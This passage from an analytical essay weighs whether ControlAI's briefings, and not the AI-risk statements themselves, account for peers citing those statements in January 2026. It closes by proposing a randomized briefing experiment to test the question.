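Some of the peers who cited the statements in January 2026 may have done so more because ControlAI briefed them than because the statements had reached them independently. A campaign with more staff could produce more citations without changing anyone's mind.

Many speakers also cite statements they already agree with. None of the 23 citations found so far comes with evidence that the speaker or author held a different view before reading the statement. The number of citations would also be a very misleading measure of support. Of the 17 that concern a statement calling for a halt, 11 only report the demand, three reject it, and three endorse it, two of them in the same Senate bill.

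Campaigners can fairly reply that supplying words to politicians is an ordinary way to influence them. The Brazilian mayors learned about reminder letters from a presentation outsiders had prepared, and some changed policy as a result. Politicians also receive far more briefings than they can use, so a peer who reads out one group's material has chosen it over others. A public endorsement can also lead to further commitments, as may have happened when Foster and Lord Goldsmith signed the letter supporting Sobel's bill.

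A legislator's existing belief does not rule out influence either, since someone who cites a statement in 2026 may have formed that belief after reading an earlier one in 2023. Showing this requires evidence of what the legislator thought before 2023, and the argument from uncredited influence has the same weakness. Where ControlAI supplied the material and organised the later letter, its work explains the sequence of events at least as well as the statements do.

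ControlAI's briefings for the January debates would help to show whether it supplied the quotations that peers used. If Goldsmith's quotations are not in them, he probably found the statements some other way. If several peers received the same quotations and only a few used them, that choice would be some evidence of those speakers' own views.

ControlAI could also run a version of the Brazilian experiment. It could pick at random which parliamentarians to brief first, send half of them a statement and the other half the same arguments without the statement, and compare what the two groups say and sign over the following year.
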